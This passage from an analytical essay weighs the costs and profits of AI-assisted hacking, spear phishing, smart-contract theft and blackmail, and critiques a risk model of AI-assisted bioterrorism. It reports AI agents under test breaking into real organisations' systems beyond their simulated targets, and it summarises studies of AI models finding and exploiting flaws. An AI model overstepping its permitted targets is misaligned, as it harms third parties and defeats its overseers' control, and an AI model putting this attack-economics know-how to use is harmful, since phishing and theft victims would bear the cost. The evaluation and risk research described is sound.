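False alarms can cost far more than the tokens, as with the cameras. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions of 5,000 tokens each. A model that costs 11 cents per million tokens can read them all for $5.50. If it wrongly flags 5% of them, and a person paid $60 an hour spends ten minutes on each alarm, checking costs $5,000. If it wrongly flags two thirds, as in Fort's test, checking costs about $67,000, more than three times the price of Anthropic's search. Two thirds is probably too high for ordinary code, because the corrected function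 in Fort's test closely resembles the faulty one and the prompt encouraged the models to look for flaws.

Fort answers that a good system around the model should filter out the false alarms. AISLE says its system has found more than 180 flaws that outsiders confirmed, in over 30 projects. In the comments on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, Fort argues that this record matches or sometimes surpasses that of Mythos, and that critics confuse it with his small experiments. The record is better evidence of what AISLE can do than the experiments are, but it doesn't include a price. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reports that the system finds bugs "at a fraction of the cost" of relying on frontier models, but gives no figure for either.

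Press coverage sometimes dropped the qualifications. *The AI cybersecurity cost equation that the Anthropic Mythos debate is missing*, an article in Compare the Cloud, says Mythos Preview costs more than 1,000 times as much as the small model for "identical results". The results were not identical, since only Mythos Preview had to find the flaw and exploit it. The ratio also uses Mythos Preview's output price of $125 per million tokens. An agent searching code uses mostly input tokens, and Mythos Preview's input price of $25 per million is about 230 times that of the small model.

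Later tests suggest that cheap models have caught up more in finding flaws than in exploiting them. Vauda reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.3, announced in August 2026, scored slightly higher than Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on a benchmark for finding and confirming real flaws, but about 20 points lower on one for exploiting them. In July, British and American government institutes had tested another open-weight model, Kimi K3, on the most serious kind of exploit. It succeeded in none of 41 attempts, while leading closed models succeeded in 20. At the closed models' success rate, an exploit costs about twice as much as an attempt. Kimi K3's true rate could still be as high as about 7%, so an exploit would cost at least about 14 times as much as an attempt.

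### The prices side by side

An asterisk marks a figure calculated from published numbers.

| Target | Information given | Cost per attempt | Cost per success | Human labour counted? | Who measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 known flaws | Public description | $3.52 | $8.80 per successful run | No; researchers judged each run | Fang and colleagues |
| The same 15 flaws | No description | About $3.52* | About $264* | No | Fang and colleagues |
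| Zero-day in QuickJS | The flaw | Up to about $30; $50 for the hardest scenario | About $150 for the hardest scenario | No; automatic check | Heelan |
| Node.js packages, most with known weaknesses | Source code | $0.089 per package | $0.05 per exploit | No; manual review | Ni and colleagues |
| 260 new Node.js packages | Source code | About $0.09 per package | $0.64 per exploitable package* | No; manual review | Ni and colleagues |
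| Ten simulated targets, nine solved | A specific target | Sometimes a few dollars | Under $50 | No | Wiz and Irregular |
| Simulated targets, broad version | A wide domain | Not given | 2 to 2.5 times higher | No | Wiz and Irregular |
| University network | About 8,000 computers to search | $18 an hour | $32 per flaw* | No | Stanford researchers |
| OpenBSD | Source code | Under $20 on average* | Under $20,000 for the most serious flaw | No; paid contractors check reports | Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic |
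| Two known Linux flaws | A list of known flaws | Not given | Under $1,000 and under $2,000, for selected successes | No; researchers spent days verifying and describing them | Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic |

Little of the 400,000-fold difference between 5 cents and $20,000 reflects the price of AI. The lower figure is the cost of an exploit for a small package, usually one with a known weakness, while the higher is the cost of finding the worst flaw in an operating system that experts had examined for decades. Several figures in the table also come from companies that sell AI models or security services and benefit if people believe that AI hacking is cheap.

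No row includes the cost of the people who set up the tests and checked the results. This omission matters most for the Node.js packages, where ten minutes of review costs more than a hundred times as much as the AI, and least for the Linux exploits, where a day of an expert's time would add only a few hundred dollars to bills of up to $1,000 and $2,000.

### The cost of a real intrusion

All these prices come from tests on copies of software, simulated companies or a network whose owner had agreed to the test. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were being tested on their hacking ability when they broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Vauda describes the incident in detail but gives no price for the attack.

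The published cost is for investigating the intrusion. OpenAI used three million hours of computing on specialised AI chips, which outside experts valued at $4 million to $15 million. Vauda compares a likely figure of $7 million with $20,000 for an attack and concludes that defence cost 350 times as much. But the $20,000 is what Anthropic paid to search OpenBSD for flaws, and that search was unrelated to the intrusion.

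A rough estimate of the attack's cost is possible. The agents took 17,600 recorded actions over four and a half days. In Fang and colleagues' experiment, each action used about 15,000 tokens of input. At that rate, and at Mythos Preview's input price:

17,600 × 15,000 × $25 / 1 million = $6,600

Agents in 2026 may well read ten times as much before each action, which would raise the cost to $66,000. Discounts for text that a model has already read would lower the cost. The estimate also leaves out agents that tried and failed, and any work not recorded in the log of actions.

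Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations or infected real computers. The models were supposed to attack only simulated targets, so dividing the total cost of the runs by three would not give the cost of an intrusion.

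## Whether automated phishing and smart-contract theft pay

A cheap exploit can still lose a criminal money, as the simple profit model of Carlini and colleagues shows. That model subtracts only the cost of finding a flaw and developing the exploit, but many attacks also cost something for each target, such as the time it takes to write an email. With that cost included:

profit = (targets × success rate × revenue per success) − fixed cost − (targets × cost per target)

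The fixed cost is whatever the attacker pays only once, such as wages for building the tool. AI can make the cost per target very low, but an email that costs 3 cents and brings in 2 cents on average still loses a cent, and a million of them lose $10,000. If the email brings in 5 cents, the attacker earns 2 cents on each and has to send enough of them to recover the fixed cost:

break-even number of targets = fixed cost / (success rate × revenue per success − cost per target)

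Researchers have applied these formulas to phishing and to theft from smart contracts, which are programs that hold cryptocurrency. For phishing, they measured how many people click but had to guess what a click is worth. They could measure the revenue from smart-contract theft, but their success rate is based on only two finds.

### Who clicks

Phishing messages trick people into opening a malicious link or giving away passwords or money. Spear phishing tailors the message to the recipient, which used to take a person's time. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested whether AI could do all of this work. They recruited 101 people around universities. Participants gave their affiliation and field of work, and expected to receive "targeted marketing emails". For half of them, an AI tool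 searched the web, compiled a profile and wrote a personal email.

The participants were split at random into four groups of about 25. The share who clicked the link was 12% for an ordinary scam email, 54% for one written by human experts, 54% for the AI's emails, and 56% for AI emails that a person could correct. With groups this small, the true rate for the AI's emails could plausibly be between 35% and 71%. The experts wrote one invitation to join a research project and sent it to their whole group, rather than tailoring it to each person.

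A much larger field study, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), found lower rates. The researchers emailed 7,741 employees of a German university. Their system started with only an email address and used open-weight models on their own hardware. It sent personalised emails to 3,310 people with public information online. A researcher wrote to another 100 such people by hand, spending seven minutes on each, and everyone else got a generic email.

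| Type of email | Clicks in Heiding and colleagues | Clicks in Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 12% | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | Not tested | 3.7% |
| Personalised by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Personalised by AI, with human corrections | 56% | Not tested |
| Written by a human expert | 54% (one email for the group) | 24.2% (one email per person) |

AI personalisation raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.5 among comparable people, although Czybik and colleagues say it almost triples the rate. Most people in their study who got a generic email had no public information online, and they seem to have been less likely to click anyway. The factor of 1.5 instead uses as its baseline the roughly 300 people who did have such information and got the AI's generic email, of whom about 7% clicked.

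The university had warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered all the rates. About 6% of the people with the most public information clicked, compared with more than 12% of the others, apparently because the models paraphrased the personal details until little of them remained. In another test, *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025), AI-written emails compromised 11% of 108 older volunteers. For people who haven't just signed up for targeted emails, 10% is probably a better guess than 54%.

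### From a click to money

Heiding and colleagues also estimated what phishing earns. Their middle case for an attacker on average Russian wages is:

revenue: 54% click × 2.35% of clicks pay × $136 = $1.72 per email

cost: 9 cents for a minute of work + 4 cents for AI + 1 cent for web domains = 14 cents

profit: $1.58 per email

They estimate that building the tool takes 260 hours at $62 an hour, or $16,120. The attacker recovers this after about 10,200 emails.

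The weakest input is the 2.35%. It is a marketing "conversion rate", the share of a website's visitors who become customers, used because no credible figure was found for how often a click on a phishing link leads to money. Conversion rates range from 0.6% in real estate to 7.9% in food and drink. A thief's rate could be lower, because a person who clicks may never enter a password, and a stolen password may not get past a second security check. The $136 comes from an industry estimate and could be far too low if the victim's password gives access to a company's network.

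The result depends heavily on both the conversion rate and the click rate:

| Share of clicks that pay | Profit per email if 54% click | Emails to break even | Profit per email if 10% click | Emails to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | $0.30 | 54,000 | −$0.06 | Never |
| 2.35% | $1.58 | 10,200 | $0.18 | 90,000 |
| 7.9% | $5.64 | 2,900 | $0.93 | 17,000 |

At a 10% click rate, the middle case requires nearly twelve times as many people as the German university employs. Without the minute of human work, the 6-cent loss would become a 3-cent profit.

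The model also leaves out the time it takes to turn a click into money, so it probably overstates profits, as Heiding and colleagues acknowledge. If an attacker spent ten minutes on each person who clicked, the 54% click rate would add 49 cents per email at Russian wages and cut the profit from $1.58 to $1.09. At average US wages it would add $3.10, and the attacker would lose money.

The claim that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable seems to come from the most favourable row, where the AI attacker earns $339 an hour and the human expert $6. Their profits per email are much closer, at $5.64 and $3.08. Most of the gap exists because the model is based on the expert spending 30 minutes on every recipient, although in the experiment one email went to the whole group. Spread over 25 people, those 30 minutes come to 1.2 minutes each, which makes the expert's profit per email about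 the same as the AI's. Heiding and colleagues argue, plausibly but without testing it, that one email wouldn't work on a larger and more varied group.

The field study provides a better comparison, because the person who wrote its human emails wrote to each recipient separately. At the study's click rates, the middle conversion rate and Russian wages, the human attacker earns about 13 cents per email and the AI attacker 18 cents. But the human can write fewer than nine emails an hour, while someone who spends a minute on each AI email can send 60. After paying for the attacker's time, the AI attacker therefore earns roughly $11 an hour, about ten times the human's $1. At US wages, both lose money.

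### Stealing from smart contracts

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that pays out cryptocurrency without a person approving each transfer. If its code has a flaw, an outsider may be able to withdraw the money directly. Researchers can run the exploit on a private copy of the blockchain and measure how much money it takes, so they don't have to estimate the proceeds from a marketing conversion rate.

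For a project of the MATS and Anthropic Fellows research training programmes, Xiao, Killian and colleagues collected 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Their benchmark, SCONE-bench, gives an AI agent a contract's code, tools for writing and testing exploits, and an hour to work. The agent succeeds if it ends with at least 0.1 more units of the blockchain's currency than it started with.

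Ten models, with eight tries each, together exploited 207 of the contracts and took $550.1 million in simulated money. Some models' training data may have described the real attacks on these contracts, so the researchers separately examined 34 contracts that attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of these, worth up to $4.6 million.

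Xiao and colleagues call the $4.6 million a lower bound on the economic harm that such abilities could enable. But it is revenue from a test in which every contract was already known to have a flaw. A real thief has to search through many contracts without flaws. The researchers recognise that the benchmark therefore can't measure profit, and they ran a second experiment to measure it.

They began with the 9.4 million contracts deployed on one blockchain, Binance Smart Chain, between April and October 2025. They kept those that issued a standard kind of token, had traded in September, had public source code, and had at least $1,000 available for trading. This left 2,849 contracts with no known flaws. GPT-5 examined each one once:

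cost: 2,849 × $1.22 = $3,476

revenue: two new flaws worth $3,694 in total

profit: $218, or $109 per flaw

The costs are for GPT-5 alone, although Sonnet 4.5 also found two flaws. They don't include the work of building the agent and choosing the contracts. At the average US wage in the phishing model, $218 pays for about six hours of that work, so a thief would probably have lost money on the whole project.

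### How much depends on one find

The more valuable flaw was in a token contract. Its developers had added a function for calculating rewards but forgot to mark it as read-only, so each call gave the caller extra tokens. Exploiting it would have earned about $2,500 in October but nearly $19,000 in June, when more money was available to trade against the token. The other flaw let anyone collect fees meant for a token's creator.

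| What the scan finds | Revenue | Profit or loss | Per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flaws, as reported | $3,694 | $218 | $109 |
| Only the smaller flaw | About $1,200 | −$2,300 | −$2,300 |
| Both flaws, with the larger at its June value | About $20,200 | $16,700 | $8,400 |
| Both flaws and one more worth $3.5 million | $3.5 million | $3.5 million | $1.2 million |

In the benchmark, Opus 4.5 took the $3.5 million from a contract called FPC. GPT-5 exploited the same flaw but took only $1.12 million, because it drained fewer of the affected trading pools. FPC and one other contract account for 92% of the $4.6 million total. The other 17 contracts average about $22,000 each.

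A find as large as FPC would pay for about a thousand scans, so scanning would be profitable even without smaller flaws if more than one scan in a thousand produced such a find. But 2,849 contracts are far too few to show whether the true rate is one scan in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand. The number of ordinary flaws is also uncertain. Even if the true average is two per scan, an attacker would by chance find one or none in about 41% of scans.

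Xiao and colleagues expect the search to become much cheaper. Over four generations of Claude models, the median number of tokens needed for a successful exploit fell by 70%. If the whole scan became 70% cheaper, the profit would rise from $218 to about $2,650. But the 70% applies only to runs that succeeded, and nearly all the money was spent on runs that found nothing. A better model might take just as long to give up on a contract with no flaw. An attacker could save money more reliably by filtering out unpromising contracts first, as the researchers suggest.

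Newer models can steal more from contracts with known flaws. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) tested Claude models on 12 contracts from exploits reported since the start of 2026. Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million in simulated money. The researchers report that revenue has been doubling every 0.7 months across recent models, but they give no costs, so we can't calculate profit from these results. Growth on these contracts must slow soon, because a model that has exploited all 12 can only gain by taking more from each.

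### Tailoring attacks to many small victims

Most people aren't worth a skilled hacker's time, which protects them from individually targeted attacks. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini and colleagues argue that AI could remove this protection. Attackers currently either study one rich target closely or hit a million people with the same crude attack, such as encrypting their files and demanding a ransom. An AI system could instead read each victim's messages and look through their photos to find what that person would pay most to keep private.

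In the profit formula, tailoring raises both the revenue per success and the cost per target, so it pays when the extra revenue exceeds the extra cost. By the same reasoning, cheaper exploits make software with fewer users worth attacking.

Carlini and colleagues tested several parts of the argument:

- **Finding passwords.** They searched half a million emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. AI models found over 600 passwords, about twice as many as a conventional tool. The search cost $60 to $100, compared with $1.50 for the tool.
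- **Finding blackmail material.** Claude 3.5 Sonnet read the emails of 150 Enron employees and correctly identified one who was having an affair with a colleague. Processing all the emails with this model would cost several thousand dollars.
- **Searching images.** An AI model searched a million images from the web for sensitive financial information. Human review left 12 that contained any. At about a cent per image, each cost roughly $830 to find.
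- **Finding flaws in obscure software.** Claude 3.7 Sonnet examined 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each, for $270. It reported 54 flaws, of which 19 were real and three were serious.
- **Acting on a compromised machine.** Claude 3.7 Sonnet added password-stealing code to five different types of web server and managed to restart four of them. In another test it filled in a $500 transfer on a bank's website for about $3 in tokens. The bank's second security check would have stopped a real theft.

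These tests show that AI can find valuable information and, with access to a machine, carry out some of the steps of a theft. None measured whether a victim would pay. If reading the Enron emails costs $3,000, or $20 per employee, the blackmailer needs to earn at least $20 more from the average victim than from ordinary ransomware. If only one person in 150 has a secret worth paying for, the blackmailer needs $3,000 from that person to cover the cost. If the same ability cost a tenth as much, $300 would be enough.

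Finding a serious flaw in the browser extensions cost $90, or 9 cents per user for an extension with 1,000 users. But the researchers checked all 54 reports themselves, because the model couldn't build and test the exploits. If each check took half an hour at $50 an hour, this work would raise the cost to $540 per serious flaw. Carlini and colleagues argue that the AI's mistakes matter little, since an attacker who fails 10% of the time loses only 10% of the value. That holds when a failed attempt costs nothing, but here 65% of the reports were false, and the researchers had to work out which ones.

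They discuss other attacks without testing them. For example, malware could imitate its victim's writing style to infect the victim's contacts, guess passwords from personal details, or switch on the camera in a household device and watch for something valuable. Heiding's phishing experiment makes the imitation attack more plausible, though its emails came from strangers rather than from a friend's hacked account.

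In May 2025, Carlini and colleagues thought all the attacks they introduced were probably too expensive to be profitable "for now", and they expected falling AI prices to change this. Cheaper AI makes every test on their list cheaper, but it doesn't reduce the work of negotiating with a blackmail victim or collecting the money.

### Laundering, arrest and competition

None of these calculations includes the cost of laundering stolen money. In the smart-contract scan, a laundering fee of more than 6% of the revenue would eliminate the $218 profit. In phishing, with a 10% click rate and the middle conversion rate, the fee could reach 56% of the revenue before the attacker lost money on each email, though that would leave nothing to pay for the tool.

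The risk of arrest has a similar effect. If an arrest would cost the smart-contract thief the equivalent of $50,000 in fines and lost freedom, a 0.44% chance of being caught would cancel the profit from the scan. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2016 simulation which found phishing so unprofitable in general that only people with a strong taste for risk would do it. AI may have changed that since, but the many people who still phish may also misjudge what it earns them.

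Competition is a greater problem for smart-contract thieves than for phishers, because only one thief can take the money in a contract. Four days after the AI found the flaw in the fee contract, a real attacker used it to steal about $1,000. An anonymous rescuer emptied the other contract and returned the money to its owners. If two thieves ran the same scan and each had an equal chance of reaching the money first, each would expect $1,847 in revenue for $3,476 in costs. More thieves would lower each one's expected revenue further, until some gave up or found a cheaper way to search.

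Defenders can use the same AI. In a test by Heiding and colleagues on 381 emails, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97% of the phishing without flagging any legitimate email. A filter that blocked 97% of an attacker's emails would cut revenue in the middle case from $1.72 per email to about 5 cents, well below the 14-cent cost. But the test included only 18 legitimate emails, so a filter that blocks one legitimate email in ten could still have flagged none of them. Attackers can also adapt. Czybik and colleagues describe an earlier system in which one AI model critiques phishing emails written by another until they no longer look suspicious.

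A smart-contract developer can run the same $1.22 check before launch that a thief would run afterwards. Averaged across the 2,849 contracts, the two flaws put $1.30 at risk per contract, so at October's values the check barely pays for the developer too. The check is worth much more for a contract that will later hold a lot of money. But many small projects have nobody who would run it. Xiao and colleagues got no reply from the developers of one flawed contract and found no way to contact the developer of the other. When Carlini and colleagues reported the flaws in the browser extensions, only one developer responded and fixed the problem.

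## Expected deaths from AI-assisted bioterrorism by lone attackers

Someone who wants to start an epidemic isn't looking for a profit, so a break-even calculation is little help in predicting whether they will try. A risk model has to estimate how many such people there are, how often they would succeed and how many others would die. Righetti, a researcher at the nonprofit GovAI, published such a model in 2025. AI companies already test whether their systems can answer hard virology questions or coach a beginner in a laboratory, and he wanted to convert the results of those tests into a yearly risk.

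The model covers only attacks in which an individual or a very small group makes a known virus and releases it to cause an epidemic. It leaves out states, larger groups and weapons that don't spread from person to person, so it doesn't estimate the total biological risk from AI.

Its main scenario concerns a future AI system that passes two tests. In a randomised trial, the system adds 10 percentage points to the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza within three months. It also helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of national-security judges rates as satisfactory. The scenario assumes no new safeguards.

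| | Without the system | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Expected deaths a year, Righetti | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Expected deaths a year, reviewers | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

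Brackets show 90% ranges. The reviewers were six specialists and five superforecasters, and their rows show medians. The figures all come from the full report. Righetti's web summary has different figures, probably because it reflects a different draft. It gives a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, about 10,000 deaths a year and $120 billion in damage.

In most years nobody would die. A yearly chance of 1.05% means one epidemic about every 95 years on average, compared with one about every 670 years at the baseline. Over a decade, the chance of at least one epidemic rises from 1.5% to 10%.

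### The six factors

The model multiplies six numbers:

expected deaths = people × share able to make the virus × share who overcome the other obstacles × share who try × chance of an epidemic × deaths in an epidemic

It estimates the first four separately for people with a PhD in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else. An arrow marks a value that changes in the AI scenario.

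| Factor | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share able to make the virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.05% → 1% |
| Share of those who would overcome the other obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| People who would try in a year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Chance that a release causes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
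| Deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

The number of people has the best evidence. For STEM graduates, Righetti starts with the 435,000 who finish a degree in the United States each year. He multiplies by 25 for the years of graduates now of working age, by 0.6 for the share with enough money, and by 3.5 to cover the rest of the world:

435,000 × 25 × 0.6 × 3.5 = 22.8 million

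He rounds this to 20 million.

He bases his estimate of the share able to make the virus partly on a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters about the steps in such an attack. The median respondent thought a STEM graduate would have a 0.8% chance of success after three months of effort, 3.5% after six and 7% after a year.

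Most people would give up before then. From past terrorist plots and the survey, Righetti estimates that of those who put in a month, 32% would last three months, 16% six months and 8% a year. So 16% stop between three and six months, 8% stop between six months and a year, and 8% carry on:

(16% × 0.8%) + (8% × 3.5%) + (8% × 7%) = 0.97%

This is the 1% in the table. More than half of it comes from the few people who continue for a year, so an AI system can raise the average substantially only if it helps people before they quit. The 1% is very uncertain. Twelve experts in an earlier study gave estimates for novices ranging from 0% to 5%, while a comparison with error rates in other technical work gave 0.02%.

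The third factor covers obstacles outside the laboratory, such as detection by the police. If there are four obstacles, each with a 30% chance of stopping the attacker, the chance of getting past all of them is 24%. In a database of terrorist plots, 10 of the 48 individuals (21%) who tried to get a biological weapon of any kind succeeded.

An epidemic here means at least 10,000 deaths. Righetti puts the chance that a known virus could cause one today at 40%, the chance that the attacker picks such a virus at 50%, and the chance that it then spreads at 80%. These multiply to 16%, which he rounds to 20%. He withholds most of the reasoning because it is sensitive. The survey's respondents split into two camps on whether such a virus is known, so a middle estimate matches few people's views.

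He uses records of natural epidemics to estimate the number of deaths. Most of the estimates he compares average between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths per event. Without the rare events that kill more than 100 million people, the averages fall to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

### A mislabelled row

The report's summary table lists slightly different values. Multiplying them as labelled gives 0.17% without the AI system, close to the published 0.15%, and 2.4% with it, more than twice the published 1.05%.

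Most of the gap comes from a labeling error in the summary. The summary gives the third factor as 67%, 33% and 33% and describes it as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped", but the body of the report defines it as the share who succeed. Using the summary's definition halves the success rate for people with PhDs and doubles it for everyone else. These errors happen to cancel at the baseline. In the AI scenario, most of the risk comes from people without a PhD, so the overestimate outweighs the underestimate.

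| Values used | Without the system | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Summary table, as labelled | 0.17% | 2.4% |
| Summary table, third factor read as success | 0.17% | 1.4% |
| Body of the report | 0.15% | 1.1% |
| Published result | 0.15% | 1.05% |

With the values from the body, the yearly chance that somebody makes and releases a virus at the baseline is:

PhDs: 150,000 × 20% × 65% × 0.3 per million = 0.585%

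STEM graduates: 20 million × 1% × 26% × 0.03 per million = 0.156%

Others: 200 million × 0.05% × 26% × 0.01 per million = 0.026%

The total is 0.77%, and a fifth of that is 0.15%. In the AI scenario, the three groups contribute 1.17%, 3.43% and 1.04%. These add up to 5.64%, and a fifth of that is about 1.1%. The PhDs' share of the risk falls from 76% to 21%.

Righetti argues that anyone skilled enough to succeed in the laboratory is probably better than average at the rest, and writes that he therefore raises the third factor to 50%. But his table still has 26% for STEM graduates and others. Using 50% for both groups would give 0.19% at the baseline and 2.0% with the AI system.

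### Medians and means

Multiplying 0.15% by 2.5 million deaths gives 3,750 rather than the published 2,000, probably because the table mixes means and medians. The 90% range for deaths in an epidemic is 100,000 to 10 million. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the median is 1 million and the mean is about 2.7 million. The 2.5 million is therefore close to the mean, while the simulation's results are medians. Multiplying 0.15% by the median of 1 million gives 1,500, which is much closer to 2,000.

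The label "expected deaths" doesn't fit a median, because an expected value is a mean. If the published ranges follow the same kind of curve, the means are about four times the medians, or roughly 8,000 deaths a year without the system and 58,000 with it. The marginal risk would then be about 50,000 deaths a year instead of the published 12,000. That is half of Greenblatt's guess for open-weight models, while the published figure is about an eighth of it. The larger number depends heavily on improbable outcomes, such as an epidemic that kills ten million people when willingness to attack is also far above the central estimate.

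### Where the sevenfold rise comes from

Righetti changes several inputs at once in the AI scenario. Adding the changes one at a time shows how much each contributes:

| Change | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| None | 0.15% |
| STEM graduates' success in the laboratory rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| The system also helps PhDs and others | 0.68% |
| Twice as many STEM graduates and others try | 1.13% |

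Only the first change comes from the imagined trial, and it accounts for about a third of the increase. The second rests on the reasonable assumption that a system able to teach graduates would also help other people. For the third, he assumes that more people will attempt an attack once they know that AI makes success more likely. This change accounts for nearly half of the increase, and no laboratory trial could measure it. By itself, it would raise the baseline only from 0.15% to 0.19%, but it has a larger effect in the scenario because many more of those people would succeed.

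AI help with attack plans doesn't change any number in his estimate. He assumes it raises the success rate outside the laboratory, but that less capable people now reach that stage and bring the rate back down.

The sevenfold rise is easier to defend than the number of deaths, because several uncertain factors are in both estimates and cancel out when the two are compared. Someone who puts the chance of an epidemic at 2% instead of 20% still gets a sevenfold rise, but with a tenth of the deaths. These shared factors also move both estimates up or down together, so the overlap between the two 90% ranges doesn't mean that the AI system might make no difference. For example, someone who is pessimistic about human malice would be near the top of both ranges.

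A second scenario adds AI that can help find new viruses as dangerous as the one that causes COVID-19. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only slightly, to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise to 52,000, mainly because he raises the estimated death toll of an epidemic from 2.5 million to 10 million.

### How many people would try

The evidence is weakest for the share of people who would try, and halving that share in every group halves the expected deaths. Righetti counts anyone who puts in at least a month of serious effort as trying. At the baseline, his rates imply about 2.6 such people a year worldwide, most of whom have almost no chance of success.

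He compares this with recorded violence. A database lists 13 cases between 1993 and 2024 of people pursuing biological agents other than toxins. If half of them had a degree, the rate among 21 million graduates over 30 years is:

6.5 / (21 million × 30) = 0.01 per million a year

Many of these people weren't trying to start an epidemic, but other plots probably never reached the database. He assumes the two errors roughly cancel out.

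His other main comparison is with plots to assassinate a US president, and here the report seems to contain a mistake. The main text gives a rate of about 32 plots per 400 million people a year, or roughly 0.1 per million. The appendix gives one plot per 400 million. With 32 plots since the Second World War and an average of 175 million American adults, the appendix is right:

32 / (175 million × 79 years) = 0.002 per million a year

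The main text's rate is more than thirty times too high. This error could greatly affect the estimate of deaths, because the 0.03 per million that he uses for STEM graduates is almost exactly the geometric mean of 0.01 and 0.1. If he did take the geometric mean of the two comparisons, the corrected figure is about 0.005 per million. Reducing the rate by the same factor in every group would cut the estimate from 12,000 extra deaths a year to about 2,000.

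The appendix's own conclusion is lower still, at one person in a billion each year, or 0.001 per million. If every group's rate were lower by the same factor of 30, the extra deaths would fall to 400.

The higher figure could still be right. Public records list about eight incidents with the poison ricin in the United States since 2000, or 0.3 a year. Some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year actually intend such attacks. An undercount that large would raise the estimate from 0.001 per million back to 0.03. Police and intelligence agencies may know of failed or abandoned plots that would help settle the question, but they don't have to publish them.

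The survey of forecasters didn't help much. Righetti summarises their answers for STEM graduates as a range from about 0.01 to 100 serious attempts per million graduates a year. He also mentions two answers of one in 1,000, which he thinks look absurd. At that rate, the world's 20 million STEM graduates alone would make 20,000 serious attempts a year. He suspects that some respondents misunderstood the question, and gives the survey less weight here than the historical comparisons.

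### From deaths to $100 billion

To express the marginal risk in dollars, Righetti uses the value of a statistical life, which is what a society is willing to pay to prevent one death. US agencies mostly use $5 million to $9 million. He takes $7 million and adjusts it for inflation to $8.75 million:

12,000 deaths × $8.75 million = $105 billion a year

A pandemic's victims would live all over the world, and worldwide estimates of the value per death are lower. At $3 million per death, which the appendix marks as preferred although the main text doesn't use it, the total is $36 billion. An estimate that varies with income gives $1.3 million per death, or $16 billion. Economic losses would add about $570,000 per death, or $7 billion. The choice between means and medians matters more than the economic losses, since 50,000 deaths at $8.75 million each would come to about $440 billion.

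He concludes that the scenario meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which is the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The 12,000 deaths meet this definition if an average that includes many years without an attack counts as thousands of deaths. The $100 billion is too small to meet the economic threshold, and almost all of it is the value placed on lives.

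He doesn't think the result would justify banning such systems. He favours specific safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests and training data that leaves out dangerous material, and compares them with requiring seat belts instead of banning cars.

### What other forecasters thought

The reviewers read a draft of the report before they made their own estimates, so their agreement with Righetti is weaker evidence than it looks. He chose specialists with differing published views and paid them $1,000 each for about five hours of work. The superforecasters got $400. Although the reviewers' medians were similar, some of their 90% ranges didn't overlap.

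The six specialists expected the AI system to have a smaller effect than he did. Their median estimate of the number of people able to carry out an attack rose from 75,000 to 350,000, while his estimate rose from 89,000 to 981,000. Their median for expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000 a year, although their median for the chance of an epidemic tripled from 0.2% to 0.6%. These two medians can rise by such different proportions because they can come from different specialists.

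Respondents to the survey by Williams and colleagues hadn't seen his estimates. On the most comparable questions, their median estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic rose from 0.3% to about 2%. Both figures are about twice his, so the rise is about sevenfold in each case. He suggests that the survey's baseline is higher partly because it includes laboratory accidents. He also co-wrote the survey and used its answers to set some of his inputs, so the two sets of estimates are only partly independent.

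### A trial with 153 novices

The scenario depends on a laboratory trial that nobody had run when Righetti built the model. The nearest equivalent so far is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which Righetti co-authored. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. They had 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly chose 77 of them to have access to the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

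Three of the tasks formed the core of the process. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five people without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% range of 0.24 to 2.62, so the AI could have made people much less or much more successful.

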